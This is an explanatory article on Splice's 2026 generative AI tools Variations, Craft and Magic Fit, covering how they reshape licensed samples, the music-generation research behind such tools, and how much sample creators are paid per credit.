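# Splice's generative AI sample tools and how they pay sample creators

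## What is Splice, and how did it work before these tools?

Splice is a music technology company in New York. Its main business is a subscription library of more than three million short recordings (drum hits, guitar riffs, sung phrases) that musicians download and build into songs. On 15 April 2026 the company announced Variations, Craft and Magic Fit, three tools that use generative AI to reshape those recordings. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice launches AI tools that compensate sample creators* (2026), Splice said that the people who made the original recordings would earn money when their sounds were used to generate new material. This extends the way Splice already paid musicians for ordinary downloads.

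### Samples and the software around them

A sample here means a short recording made for other people to reuse in new music. The word also covers a fragment lifted from an existing record, which is an older and legally riskier practice. The two basic kinds of sample are one-shots and loops. Splice's technical requirements for sample creators (the musicians, sound designers and labels whose recordings it distributes) define a one-shot as a sound that plays once when triggered, such as a kick drum, a clap or a single chord. A loop repeats, so its end has to run smoothly into its beginning. For this reason, a standard loop lasts exactly 4, 8 or 16 bars, and the creator adds fades of under three milliseconds at both ends to remove clicks. Splice also takes fills, which cover a gap of a bar or two, and "songstarters", which are loops that already combine several instruments and leave the producer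 to add drums or a vocal.

The producer, the person who builds the track, assembles all this in a digital audio workstation, or DAW. Sound On Sound's *DAW Software* describes a DAW as software for capturing, modifying and creating audio. Well-known examples are Ableton Live, Logic and Pro Tools. A plugin is a smaller program that runs inside the DAW, often an instrument or effect. Splice's main plugin, Splice Sounds, lets a producer search the Splice library without leaving the DAW.

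Producers build songs from other people's playing partly because they lack equipment and money. In *Inside Track*, Tingen's 2024 interview for Sound On Sound, Julian Bunetta, a songwriter and producer who later had hits with One Direction, recalled having no microphones in his bedroom at 17, so he did everything with samples. On early jobs, he couldn't afford a $200 guitarist out of a $350 fee for a whole production, so he played the bass, guitar and keyboard parts himself. Learning to do that takes years, while adding a sample takes seconds.

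Producers also have a musical reason to use samples. In a 2019 article on copyright, Splice pointed out that many popular genres, and the sample industry itself, grew out of people reshaping sounds from other people's records. A borrowed phrase can also give a producer an idea they would not have had alone, and some sample creators record with that in mind. The guitarist Sammy Boller, interviewed for Splice's *Melodic Guitar Tapping by Sammy Boller*, supplied each riff in two versions, one with amplifier and effects, ready to drop into a song, and one with only the bare guitar signal, so producers could shape the tone themselves.

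### Where the sounds come from

Steve Martocci and the sound engineer Matt Aimonetti founded Splice in 2013. Attack Magazine, which first spoke to the company in 2014, recalls that before the library Splice had a tool for collaborating on music, later named Splice Studio, which it closed in 2023. The library, Splice Sounds, opened in 2015. Splice's *The future of Music Creation Is here* describes the library's novelty as letting people take royalty-free samples one at a time. Until then, a producer who wanted one snare drum often had to buy the whole pack that contained it. For the people who recorded the sounds, the change meant that each sound had to attract its own buyers.

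Splice's *You've paid $25 million to musicians* lists sound designers, producers, vocalists and instrumentalists as contributors to the Splice library, some of them household names and some working independently. Others contribute through a sample label. *Duson Audio* (O'Leary, 2021), a Berklee College of Music project about starting one, compares a sample label to a record label that signs producers, musicians and sound engineers instead of recording artists, and sells to music makers instead of listeners.

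A newcomer who wants to sell samples on Splice must first fill in a form, and the company's Content team gets in touch if it is interested, as Splice's *How do I submit my own samples / packs to sell* explains. The recordings must then meet technical standards for things like file format (24-bit WAV), background noise and distortion, as well as rules about where the sounds came from. Splice's *Quality Principles* prohibit creators from submitting anything taken or derived from another company's sound pack, from copyrighted music or from certain sample-based instruments, even if they have layered it with new material or processed it beyond recognition. Creators must also be able to show where a sound came from if Splice asks, for instance with project files or session agreements. If Splice has any doubt about a sound's origin, the creator must withdraw it from the submission.

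These rules put most of the burden of proof on the creator. They let Splice demand evidence but do not require it to examine the project file for every sample. In the 2019 copyright article, Splice acknowledged that originality problems had come up before and probably would again. When they do, it investigates and may warn everyone who has bought the sound.

Splice bars creators from using any existing Splice sample as the starting point for a new one. It also discourages near-duplicates, giving the example of someone who records a single kick drum, pitches it five ways and presents the results as five kicks. Since the AI launch, Splice's own Variations tool has done something close to what Splice tells creators not to do, generating new versions of a catalogue sound at a producer's request. The commercial reason for the rules doesn't carry over directly, though, because near-copies clutter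 a catalogue that everyone has to search, whereas a version made for one producer need not.

### Credits

Subscribers get credits each month, about 100 on the basic plan and 200 on the next one up, according to Splice's help page on its plans. Every sample costs one credit, however long or complex it is. Presets (saved settings for a synthesiser) and MIDI patterns (notes stored as instructions, without any sound) can cost up to three. Unused credits roll over to the next month. Subscribers who cancel lose any unused credits 28 days after their last billing period ends, but they keep every sound they have already downloaded.

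Producers can listen to sounds in the library for free. Splice's current plans page, *Everything you need to finish your next release*, describes a plugin called Bridge that lets producers hear sounds in their own projects before using a credit. Sound On Sound found a similar feature in the Splice browser built into Pro Tools, which can time-stretch and transpose a sample so that the producer hears it in context. Producers could therefore fit a sound to a song's tempo and key before the generative tools arrived, but they were still hearing the original recording with its speed or pitch changed.

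When a producer finds a sound that fits, they click a plus sign beside it. According to Splice, that click in the Splice Sounds plugin spends the credit and licenses the sample, and the file downloads to the producer's computer. The producer then drags it into the project.

Licensing a sound usually uses a credit, but some subscribers can license up to 100 samples a day inside a particular DAW without spending any. Splice's *Does licensing sounds in Studio Pro cost credits?* describes this exception for one such program.

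### One guitar loop

In July 2021, a producer known as Oliver released Power Tools Sample Pack III on Splice. He told Shimazu (2021), in the Splice blog post *Oliver on his most iconic loops, new sounds*, that almost all of the pack was made from scratch and that other sound designers had contributed to give it more variety. One file, a guitar part, was named "OLIVER_104_pop_loop_surf_dad_rhythm_lead_C.wav". Most of the name helps producers search, including the tempo (104 beats per minute), the type (pop loop) and the key (C), while "surf dad" is meant to be memorable. The name starts with "OLIVER" because the pack is his, but one of the other sound designers may have played the guitar.

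Two years later, Bunetta wrote "Espresso" with the singer Sabrina Carpenter and the songwriters Amy Allen and Steph Jones in a rented studio outside Paris. In Music Week's *Hitmakers*, Bunetta recalls setting a tempo, pulling up some chords and finding a guitar loop that "felt cool", then changing the chords and making a bassline. The four had the core of the song in about 20 minutes and refined it for another three or four hours that day. Bunetta and Carpenter kept adjusting it until its release in April 2024. It spent seven weeks at number one in the UK and passed 1.5 billion streams on Spotify the same year.

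Bunetta does not say in that account where the loop came from, but listeners worked it out. MusicRadar's *Everyone can make this tune* reported on a TikTok video in which a producer called Pastel opened Splice, found the "surf dad" file and rebuilt the beat around it. Pastel also matched the drums to another loop from the same pack, slowed from 105 to 104 beats per minute, and found what appears to be the source of a drum fill. Splice's *Oliver talks production tips, the “Espresso” sample, ’00s hip hop, and more*, published in January 2026, treats it as common knowledge that the song is built on one of Oliver's loops.

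In the introduction to The Verge's *Splice CEO Kakul Srivastava on why push-button AI is “insulting” to musicians*, the host overstates Splice's part in "Espresso" by describing the song as composed almost entirely out of Splice loops. The bassline was Bunetta's, and MusicRadar also lists several synthesiser parts, the lyrics and Carpenter's vocal as elements that didn't come from loops. Still, many people would recognise the guitar groove first, and any subscriber could get it for one credit.

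### What Oliver is owed

Splice's samples are royalty-free, which means that a producer who has licensed a sound can use it in new music without asking permission again or owing anything more when the song earns money. The term does not mean that the samples are free of charge. Splice says that neither it nor the sample creator claims ownership of the resulting song, provided the producer follows the licence. A producer who needs proof, for example because a distributor has questioned a release, can have Splice generate a certified licence as a PDF.

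The sample creator earns earlier, when a producer licenses the sound, and the payment doesn't depend on what happens to the sound afterwards. This is pay-on-download, a phrase the founder of the sample label Afroplug used when welcoming the AI tools, according to Music Business Worldwide. Under these terms, the 1.5 billion streams of "Espresso" did not entitle Oliver to any further payment. A producer who licensed the same loop for a song nobody heard would trigger a payment just as Bunetta's licence would have.

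Whether that is a good deal for creators depends on how often their sounds are downloaded. It is plainly a bad deal for a loop that ends up in a worldwide hit, but the great majority of sounds never end up in one, and the payment at the time of licensing is likely the only money they would ever have earned. In early 2023, Splice told Music Business Worldwide, for its interview *We're in a renaissance for creativity*, that users were downloading 30 million sounds a month. Spread evenly over a catalogue of two to three million sounds, that would be ten to fifteen downloads per sound each month, though the real distribution is surely far more uneven.

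Paying per download is also practical because nobody has to detect a sample in a finished song for its creator to be paid. Oliver often finds out about placements by ear. In the January 2026 piece, Splice quotes Oliver on recently recognising a drum loop from the same pack in "Pink Venom", by the Korean group BLACKPINK.

Credit in the sense of being named on the work is less secure. On its plans page, Splice promises to add a sound to the catalogue only if its creator is ["both credited and paid"](Splice).

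That promise applies to Splice's own catalogue and products, not to the songs that producers make. Music Week lists Carpenter, Bunetta, Allen and Jones as the writers and producer of "Espresso", but not Oliver.

Producers face a drawback too, because their licences are not exclusive and anyone else can build a song on the same loop. In 2020 the singer Asher Monroe accused Justin Bieber of stealing a melody, but both songs drew on the same Splice pack, by the British producer Laxcity. A tool that turns a popular loop into something no other subscriber has would address this problem.

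### From library to AI tools

In 2021, Splice raised $55 million at a valuation of nearly $500 million, in a round led by Goldman Sachs's growth-investment arm, according to Music Business Worldwide. Kakul Srivastava, a former Adobe executive, replaced Martocci as chief executive the following year.

Splice then expanded beyond its library by buying two companies. In April 2025 it bought Spitfire Audio, a London company that records musicians note by note and turns the recordings into software instruments, for a reported $50 million. Later that year Splice released Splice INSTRUMENT, a plugin that drew on Spitfire's LABS catalogue and now hosts Craft. In January 2026 it bought Kits AI, which makes software that uses AI to create and alter voices. Music Business Worldwide describes both deals as part of an aggressive expansion into AI.

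Splice continued to expand after the April launch, releasing a test version of its own DAW, Splice Create, for Mac in November 2026. Synthtopia's *Splice Create Combines A Full DAW With Integrated Sound Library* (2026) lists sample variations, the sound library and the instruments from Splice INSTRUMENT among its features. A producer can now find a sound, alter it with AI and arrange a complete song without leaving Splice's software.

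## What do Variations, Craft and Magic Fit do to a sound?

Splice announced the three tools on 15 April 2026 and made Variations and Craft available immediately. Variations makes new versions of a loop in the key and tempo the producer needs, and Craft turns a loop into an instrument that the producer plays from a keyboard. Splice promised Magic Fit for the summer but had probably still not released it by late November.

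### Release dates

Splice released Variations first, in the public beta of its Splice Sounds plugin, which opened on 3 April, twelve days before the announcement. In the press text, which Rekkerd reprinted, Splice listed Variations and Craft as available and gave "Summer 2026" for Magic Fit. It described Magic Fit in one sentence, as adapting any Splice sound to the "harmonic and rhythmic context" of a session. That presumably means the chords and rhythm of what the producer already has in the DAW. MusicRadar's *Splice launches generative AI tools that fairly compensate sample creators* noted that Splice had given no further details.

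Magic Fit seems to have missed its planned release date. Splice's notes for version 0.9.0 of the plugin, online at the end of July, still listed features named Blend and Fit as "coming soon". Splice's help page for Variations had the same sentence on 23 November. That page alone would be weak evidence, since companies forget to update help pages. But Splice updated the plugin's FAQ at least as far as version 0.13.0, and in mid-November the FAQ listed Search with Sound, Variations and Drum Pads as the plugin's creative features, without Fit. Synthtopia's November feature list for Splice Create includes sample variations and a search for samples that suit a project's harmony, but nothing that reshapes a sound to match that harmony.

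Splice hasn't confirmed that the plugin's Fit is the Magic Fit announced in April, though it's hard to see what else it would be. Blend goes back to Soundcheck, Splice's 2025 trials of experimental tools. At the time, Splice described Blend as combining the sonic texture of different sounds. *SPLICE latest to go AI* (bermudagold, 2026), a post on the KVR Audio music software forum, reproduces that description.

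### One loop through Variations

Splice demonstrates Variations on its website with five loops from the catalogue. One is an acoustic guitar part in E minor at 71 beats per minute (BPM), from the pack Jaded II. Suppose a producer likes this guitar but is working on a song in A minor at 90 BPM.

Like the Splice browser in Pro Tools, the plugin can transpose and time-stretch the original recording to fit, according to Splice's version 0.9.0 notes. Every note of the guitar part moves up by five semitones, and an eight-bar loop now lasts 21 seconds instead of 27. The key and tempo match, but the guitarist's chords keep their original order and rhythm. If the song moves to a different chord in the third bar, the two will clash there. Transposing also can't turn a minor part into a major one, because it moves every note by the same amount.

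With Variations, the producer opens the tool menu beside the loop, selects Variations and, if the loop isn't in their library yet, licenses it for one credit. The plugin then generates five new versions. By default these take the key and tempo set in the plugin and the DAW, so the guitar part goes from E minor at 71 BPM to A minor at 90. The notes themselves can change too, and Splice gives the producer three controls over them:

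- Scale sets which family of notes the new versions draw on. On the Auto setting, the tool learns the scale from the sample, which for this loop should mean a minor one.
- Pitch weights make particular notes more likely. If the song leans on a D minor chord, the producer can turn up D, F and A.
- Adherence sets how strictly the new versions follow those weights.

As far as Splice describes them, the weights apply to a whole loop, not to individual bars. A producer can push the guitar towards the notes of a song's chords but can't set D minor for bar three and E minor for bar four. The claim in the Splice beta announcement that Variations can make any sample match a chord progression therefore seems overstated. Magic Fit seems better suited to following chords as they change.

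The controls also appear to have changed since the launch. In its April guide, Splice told producers to set a key and adjust a Complexity knob "to taste", without defining complexity. The November help page doesn't mention the knob.

The producer can listen to all five versions before choosing. Each one they want to use costs another credit, which Splice counts as a payment to the creator of the source sample. If the producer doesn't already have the source, one variation costs two credits in total and all five cost six. The producer also has to pay for the original before hearing whether the tool can do anything useful with it, which is awkward. On the KVR forum, bermudagold worried that a credit per variation would make it hard to keep track of spending.

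Everything the producer generates goes into a tab named Created, which lists its key and tempo and keeps it for later sessions. The help page shows five variations of a horn part, all in D sharp minor, at 120 BPM and 16 seconds long. At that tempo, 16 seconds is exactly eight bars of four beats, so a variation can go into a song like an ordinary loop.

Splice is less clear about whether Variations works on sounds from outside its catalogue. In the version 0.9.0 notes, it says producers can select a Splice sample, drag in a file from their computer or record audio from the DAW, and then, among other things, create variations of the "selected or recorded" sound. But in the FAQ, Splice describes Variations only as a tool for Splice samples and says every variation starts from one. If producers can use their own recordings, some variations will have no sample creator to pay.

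### How a model can change the notes and keep the guitar

Splice has not disclosed what kind of model Variations uses. In 2021, Alejandro Koretzky, its vice president of applied AI research, and Rajashekharappa presented a model that generated spectrograms of drum sounds at ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval. A spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The model was a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They also identified the problem of giving users separate, understandable controls over different qualities of a generated sound, which matters for Variations too. But the paper is five years older than the tool, and Splice has not said that the two are related.

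More recent research gives a reasonable idea of how such a tool can work. Kim, Kim and colleagues built a close match, MixAudio, at the Seoul company Neutune and the university KAIST, and describe it in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026). MixAudio generates stems, the separate instrument parts of a track, from other recordings without text instructions.

MixAudio first compresses the audio. A CD-quality recording has 44,100 numbers per second in each channel, which is a lot for a model to predict one by one. To shorten this, MixAudio uses a neural codec, a pair of networks trained to turn sound into a much shorter series of tokens and back. The tokens come in layers. At each moment, the first token gives a rough approximation of the sound, and each further token corrects some of the remaining error.

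The generator then receives its conditions, the information its output has to follow. These include the prompt, a short recording of the instrument to imitate, and the context, a mix of the song's existing parts. MixAudio also gets the song's key and beat positions. The generator uses these to predict the tokens of a new part, and the codec turns those tokens into audio.

If Variations works in a similar way, the E minor guitar loop is the prompt, and the key of A minor and a tempo of 90 beats per minute are the other conditions. The model would produce a new performance, with new notes, on what should sound like the same guitar, rather than edit the original waveform.

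Many music generators use a different method for the middle step. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anysynth*, use flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into sound. During training they take the spectrogram of a real recording, $x$, and some random noise, $z$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)z + tx$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t = 1$ it is the real spectrogram. The network takes the mixture and the conditions as input and learns to predict $x - z$, the direction from the noise to the real spectrogram. To make a new sound, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. A final network, the vocoder, turns the finished spectrogram into audio.

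Because the starting noise is random, the same settings give a different result each time, and a tool can offer five versions by running five times. *ACE-Step* (2025) describes a more controlled way to make variations with a music generator, by adding some fresh noise to the original starting noise. Adding only a little should give a result similar to the first.

Flow matching also suggests how a control like adherence could work. Jing and colleagues' program computes the direction once with the notes as a condition and once without them, then exaggerates the difference. The more it exaggerates, the more strongly the output follows the notes. Timbre has its own setting. Splice may use a different method, but this is a common way to control how closely a generative model follows an instruction.

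Changing what the guitar plays while keeping its sound is difficult because a model's compressed version of the audio doesn't store timbre and notes separately. *Diffusion Timbre Transfer Via Mutual Information Guided Inpainting* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, changing the instrument while preserving the melody. Its method identifies which channels of the compressed audio carry mostly timbre and adds noise only to those. As the model removes the noise, the program repeatedly restores the channels that carry mostly pitch and rhythm.

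Another approach is to train separate controls into the generator. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes two examples. Music ControlNet has an extra branch that takes in a melody, a rhythm or a pattern of loudness, and AP-Adapter adds an audio prompt to a finished model without retraining it. A company like Splice could therefore add controls to an existing generator without building a new one.

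Kim and colleagues tested directly whether timbre and harmony can move separately. They removed some of the stems from sections of multi-track recordings and had MixAudio regenerate them. The prompt for each missing stem was an excerpt from the real one, and the remaining stems served as the context. The full test set had 6,810 sections and 15,034 missing stems, and this experiment used the sections that had a context, about three-quarters of them. The researchers then replaced either the prompt or the context with one from a different track, kept the other unchanged and generated the stem again. When they replaced the context, they also replaced its key and beat positions.

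They measured timbre with a standard numerical summary of tone colour, and measured harmony by comparing which notes of the scale were sounding in each bar. For timbre, unrelated clips scored 0.66 and a stem scored 0.92 against its own prompt. For harmony, the scores were 0.02 and 0.20. Harmony scores are low even for a good match, probably because a single instrument plays only some of the notes in a song. The researchers ran the same test on a later version of ACE-Step.

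| Input replaced | Similarity measured | MixAudio, before and after | ACE-Step 1.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Timbre, to the new prompt | 0.63, 0.89 | 0.69, 0.85 |
| Prompt | Timbre, to the old prompt | 0.92, 0.64 | 0.88, 0.70 |
| Prompt | Harmony, to the unchanged context | 0.20, 0.22 | 0.10, 0.06 |
| Context | Harmony, to the new context | 0.00, 0.21 | 0.00, 0.06 |
| Context | Harmony, to the old context | 0.21, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.06 |
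| Context | Timbre, to the unchanged prompt | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.87 |

When Kim and colleagues gave MixAudio a new context, the harmony of its output moved almost completely from the old song to the new one, while the timbre barely changed. Variations must do roughly the same to the guitar loop, so Splice's basic claim is technically plausible. However, the researchers were assessing their own system, their timbre measure is coarse enough to miss differences that a guitarist would hear, and they left out vocals, which Splice sells in large numbers.

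ACE-Step did much worse on harmony. It copied the timbre of the prompt fairly well but hardly responded to the music around it. Fitting a new part to existing chords may be harder than imitating an instrument. This could be one reason Magic Fit is late, though Splice has not explained the delay.

### Craft

Craft turns a licensed loop into an instrument the producer can play. In Splice INSTRUMENT, the producer opens a tab of their licensed loops, points at one and clicks "craft". When the new instrument is ready, it downloads to their computer and loads automatically. According to Splice's help page, Craft requires a Creator or Creator+ plan.

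There are two older ways to make an instrument out of recordings. The quick one is to pitch-shift a single sample. Apple's *Edit and play single samples with Quick Sampler in Logic Pro* explains how to use one sampler that turns an audio file into an instrument. In the simplest form of pitch-shifting, a higher key plays the file faster, so a note an octave up lasts half as long. The tone also changes. In a guitar recording, for example, the resonances of the guitar's body rise along with the pitch of the string. Software can correct the length by stretching the sound, but large shifts still tend to sound unnatural.

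The slow way is to record the instrument at many pitches and assign each recording to its own part of the keyboard. Even a few samples from different octaves can sound more realistic than one sample stretched across the whole range, according to Sound On Sound. Splice's *How to make your own multi-sample instrument (free kalimba included)* says the best such instruments contain thousands of recordings. Spitfire Audio works this way, which requires musicians, a studio and a lot of editing.

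Both methods work best with recordings of single notes, but a loop contains many notes, often several at once. If a producer puts the guitar loop into an ordinary sampler, each key plays the whole phrase at a different pitch. To offer individual notes, a program has to distinguish the guitar's sound from the phrase it is playing, then estimate how the guitar would sound on notes that aren't in the loop.

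It's unclear how much of this Craft does. Splice says only that its "internal AI models" analyse the frequencies in the sample and turn it into "playable rhythms and textures". The word "rhythms" suggests some keys may play patterns and not just single notes. An earlier prototype named Play seems closer to the slow method. Splice's research lab described it as making a "multi-sample playable preset inspired by the original instrument", which implies software generates the set of notes that Spitfire would record. Splice hasn't said whether Craft uses the same technique.

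The finished instrument contains the original sample and 12 alternatives. Splice also calls these alternatives variations, but they are not the separately licensed files that the Variations tool makes. The producer switches between sounds with keyswitches, which are keys at the low end of the keyboard, and can refine the result with sound-shaping controls. Splice's help page inconsistently describes the alternatives as having a "slightly different tonal quality" and as able to produce "drastically different results". Devon Johnson, a producer, demonstrated Craft on a flute loop in a July video for Splice.

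Splice also advertises more than its help page describes. Its page promoting the AI tools invites producers to craft "the one-shot, the texture, the vocal chop" they have been using, but according to the help page, only samples that aren't one-shots appear in the Craft tab. The exclusion is strange, since a one-shot of a single note is the easiest material for a conventional sampler. Craft's models may need a longer recording, or Splice may see no need for the tool where a sampler already works.

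*Anysynth* gives some support to the first explanation. Jing and colleagues trained a model on 4,760 hours of keyboard, guitar and bass sounds, then gave it a short recording of an instrument, a list of the notes in it and a list of new notes to play. The output scored 0.835 for similarity of timbre to the real instrument with three seconds of reference audio, 0.856 with eight seconds and 0.854 with 15. Most of the improvement therefore came by eight seconds, and a four-bar loop at 90 BPM lasts nearly 11.

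The experiment also showed that the model matches timbre better when it uses the reference recording directly instead of a fixed-length summary. *TokenSynth* (2025) describes an older system that relies on such a summary. When Jing and colleagues gave their own model a summary of that kind, its timbre score fell to about 0.73 and hardly changed with longer recordings. The summary may be enough to identify an acoustic guitar, but it loses the pick hitting the string and the sound of the room, which account for much of the difference between guitar recordings.

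A synthesiser of this kind can generate its sound while the musician plays. *LiveSynth* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes one that does this, imitating an instrument from a recording. On a MacBook Air with Apple's M3 chip, it needed 8.8 milliseconds to compute each 10 milliseconds of audio, which is just fast enough. Craft, by contrast, makes the producer wait and then download a preset, so Splice probably does most of the AI processing before the producer plays a note.

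### How good the results sound

In its beta announcement, Splice promised high-quality versions of any sample in any key or tempo "with no artifacts". In Splice's launch text, which Rekkerd reprinted, Koretzky said the tools could transform any sound "while still preserving its DNA".

An artifact is audible damage from processing, such as a metallic ring or a blurred attack on a note. Splice's claim of "no artifacts" makes sense as a comparison with stretching. Speeding up a recording by 27% can cause artifacts, while a model that generates a new performance at 90 BPM has nothing to stretch. But generative models also produce artifacts. When Kim and colleagues tried to compare MixAudio with the larger of two ACE-Step models, that model produced only artifact-laden output in the mode they needed, so they used the smaller one. Splice may well have a better model, but no developer could check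 that it produces no artifacts for any of three million sounds at any tempo.

The word "DNA" is harder to test, partly because Splice uses it inconsistently. Its research lab defines the DNA of a sound as "its timbre, structure, and style", but the launch text says that Variations lets producers adjust a sample's structure, so the tool can't preserve all three when they do. A more defensible claim is that a variation keeps its source's timbre and some of the playing style.

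Real recordings of the kind Splice sells are a hard test even for that. Jing and colleagues tried their model on four collections of sound, including GuitarSet, a set of live guitar performances. The real GuitarSet recordings scored 0.928 for timbre and the generated ones 0.805, the widest gap of the four collections. The generated versions scored slightly higher than the real ones for note accuracy, so the model kept the notes but made the guitar sound recognisably different. This is little evidence of how good Splice's undisclosed model is, but a producer who chose the Jaded II loop for the sound of that particular guitar has reason to listen for the same fault.

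Independent listening tests of Splice's tools are hard to find. MusicRadar's launch report explains the features but does not judge the sound. In late May, six weeks after the launch, bermudagold reported finding no audio examples from the plugin or the earlier trials. Splice has demonstrations on its own site, but it chose them itself, and five loops are a very small sample of the catalogue.

A useful test would compare each variation both with its own source and with other recordings of the same instrument. Kim and colleagues showed why the second comparison matters when they scored playing style. On MoisesDB, a public collection of stems, ACE-Step's output matched its prompts better than MixAudio's did, by 0.652 to 0.582. But ACE-Step also scored 0.264 against prompts from unrelated tracks, compared with MixAudio's 0.124, because its outputs tended to resemble one another. Subtracting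 the scores for unrelated tracks put MixAudio ahead. A variation of the Jaded II loop could likewise sound like a good acoustic guitar but take little from the original guitarist's playing. Splice has not published a comparison that would show whether this happens.

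## When is a sample creator paid, and how much?

The credit for a variation counts towards the guitarist's original loop because the producer chose that loop as the source. Splice doesn't measure how much of the guitarist's playing survives in the variation, so the credit counts even if the two files have little in common. This makes the credits easy to follow, but it's much harder to establish what they're worth to the creator because Splice doesn't publish what it pays for each one.

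### Three credits for a guitar part

A producer who wants the Jaded II guitar loop in A minor and keeps two of the five variations spends three credits, including one for the original loop. All three count towards paying the loop's creator. Splice's help page lists no charge for generating or listening to variations.

The "creator" may be a company. The loop's filename begins with "91V", which probably stands for 91Vocals, a label run by the vocalist Kate Wild, according to Splice. If so, Splice presumably pays the label, and the guitarist gets whatever the label agreed to, perhaps a share of the royalties or a single fee for the recording session. Another filename among the five loops in Splice's online demonstration begins with "SOULSURPLUS". Splice bought the label Soul Surplus in 2019 or 2020. It doesn't explain who gets paid when the source belongs to a label Splice owns.

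In its launch press release, Splice (2026) described the payment more broadly, promising creators compensation "each time their sound is used as a source" as well as for each download of a variation. This matches the help page when a producer licenses a loop and immediately varies it. The match is less clear if the producer licensed the loop in 2022. That producer can generate five versions today, change the pitch weights, generate five more and reject all ten. The loop has then served as a source twice, but the producer hasn't spent a credit on it since 2022.

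"Used as a source" most likely just means licensed. In the April beta announcement, Splice wrote that producers must first add the source to their library "by using credits", and that downloading a variation compensates the creator "again". Splice has also used the word "use" loosely for years. In 2020 Steve Martocci, then its chief executive, told Variety that musicians earned money "every time" producers used Splice Sounds, although a producer who put one drum loop in ten songs paid for it once.

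Splice promises on its plans page, "We won't generate from anyone's work without paying them again." Taken literally, Splice would have to pay the creator again before generating any variations. But according to the help page, the plugin first generates five variations, and Splice pays the creator again only if the producer licenses one. Either Splice makes a payment for generation that it mentions nowhere else, or the promise is about downloads.

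Splice writes on its promotional page for the tools, *Make it till you make it*, that the creator "gets paid another credit when a variation is used". Splice reports creators' royalties in dollars, so this presumably means that it records a variation as it would an ordinary sample download. MusicRadar seems to have understood it that way, reporting at the launch that Splice would compensate creators "equally" for the use of variations. Confirming that variations and ordinary downloads earn the same rate would require a contract or a royalty statement.

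### What Craft pays

Splice's April press release has the subheading "With Variations and Craft, sample creators get paid for AI-generated outputs". The body sets out the payment for Variations but describes Craft without mentioning money. Splice's promotional pages follow the same pattern.

A producer has to license a loop before crafting it, so the creator has normally earned one credit by then. It's unclear whether they earn anything more. Splice's instructions for Craft don't mention a credit at any step. MusicRadar's *For the first time we're moving beyond samples* explains that subscribers can also load any of Splice INSTRUMENT's ordinary presets without using credits.

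An earlier statement from Splice suggests the opposite. During the 2025 trials, it introduced Variations alongside Play, a prototype resembling Craft, and wrote that "each use triggers a licensing event" that compensates the original creators. KVR forum user bermudagold preserved the text. If Splice kept that rule, it must be paying creators for Craft out of subscription income without charging the producer a credit. It could easily do so, but it hasn't said that it does. The subheading would also be true in a weaker sense if Splice paid creators only for the original loop.

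Whether Craft pays extra matters to creators because the two tools partly compete. A producer who wants new notes on the Jaded II guitar can license a variation, which takes two credits including the source, or craft the loop and play the notes themselves, which takes one. If Craft pays nothing extra, the creator earns half as much when the producer crafts the loop, even though the producer then has an instrument that can supply guitar parts for any number of songs.

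### What a credit costs

In November 2026, Splice charged $19.99 a month for its Creator plan, with about 200 downloads, and $12.99 a month, billed yearly, for its Sounds plan, with about 100. It offered new Creator subscribers their first month for $4.99, and has also sold a full year of Creator for $168. If each offer includes the plan's usual credits and the subscriber spends them all, three credits cost very different amounts depending on the offer.

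| Offer | Price per credit | One source and two variations |
|---|---|---|
| Creator, standard monthly price | 10 cents | 30 cents |
| Sounds, billed yearly | 13 cents | 39 cents |
| Creator, $168 for a year | 7 cents | 21 cents |
| Creator, $4.99 first month | 2.5 cents | 7.5 cents |

The producer pays these amounts, and the creator receives only part of them. The Creator subscription also pays for Splice INSTRUMENT and other software, which leaves less for each credit. But unused credits raise the price of each credit used, so a Creator subscriber who spends only 100 of 200 credits has paid 20 cents for each one spent.

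Splice does not publish the creator's share. Sanchez compared four sample shops in *Sample Pack Sales*, a guide for producers, and found no payout percentage on Splice's pages as of August 2026. Of the other three, only Producer Loops published one, which was 50% of the price after some deductions. Creators who talk publicly about their Splice income tend not to give a rate.

Splice itself complained about this sort of secrecy in October 2018, writing in *We’re celebrating $10 million paid to artists* that many creators couldn't find partnerships "with transparent terms". Creators who sign with Splice presumably learn their own terms, but a musician deciding whether to apply can't look them up.

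It is also unclear whether creators have benefited from higher prices. In February 2021, a Splice Sounds subscription started at $7.99 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice closes $55m Series D funding round led by Goldman Sachs* (2021). The $12.99 plan costs 63% more. Creators would have shared in that increase if they were paid a percentage, but not if they were paid a fixed amount per download.

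### What creators have earned

Splice used to announce its total payments to creators regularly. Splice's *Music Sounds Better With You* gave the first figure, just over $5 million between the library's opening in 2015 and December 2017. The total reached $10 million by October 2018. Splice (2019) put it at $15 million that March, and by 10 February 2020 it was $25 million. During the pandemic, Splice paid creators a record $15 million in 2020 alone.

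Together, these figures imply a total close to $40 million by the end of 2020. Yet in early 2023, Music Business Worldwide still gave Splice's reported total as "over $30 million", which must have been an old number. Splice doesn't seem to have announced a newer one.

In an interview The Verge released in March 2025, Splice's chief executive, Kakul Srivastava, said that the revenue Splice had shared with artists "over time" was "at an all-time high", but she gave no amount (Patel, *Splice CEO Kakul Srivastava on where to draw hard lines around AI*). She probably meant that the current rate of payment was a record, since a running total can't fall and so is always at its highest.

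The published figures allow a rough guess at pay per download. Splice reported 30 million monthly downloads in early 2023, a rate of 360 million a year. If Splice paid creators at least as much that year as in 2020, the average was at least $15 million divided by 360 million, or about 4 cents. I would trust only the order of magnitude, because the figures come from different years and the downloads probably include some for which Splice pays less than usual or nothing.

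At 4 cents each, the guitar loop and two variations that the producer licensed would have earned the loop's creator 12 cents, including 8 cents from the variations. A pack of 100 sounds with average download numbers would bring in $40 to $60 a month, before a label took any share.

Popular creators earn far more than the average. The singer KARRA was a manager at a sandwich shop when she made her first Splice pack. By early 2020 producers had downloaded sounds from one of her packs more than a million times, which at 4 cents each would be about $40,000. She told Variety that her quarterly payouts were "life-changing money" and gave her a stability that songwriting didn't. Krs., a producer based in Jamaica, had sold drum kits on his own for three years before joining Splice. According to Splice, his first pack there made four times his annual income within three months.

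Srivastava told Patel that some creators make "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while for others Splice is one part of a musical career. She didn't say how many creators make that much, or whether they make it in a year or in total. KARRA and Krs. are also examples that Splice picked to attract other creators. Splice hasn't provided a median, which would be much more useful to someone thinking of recording a pack.

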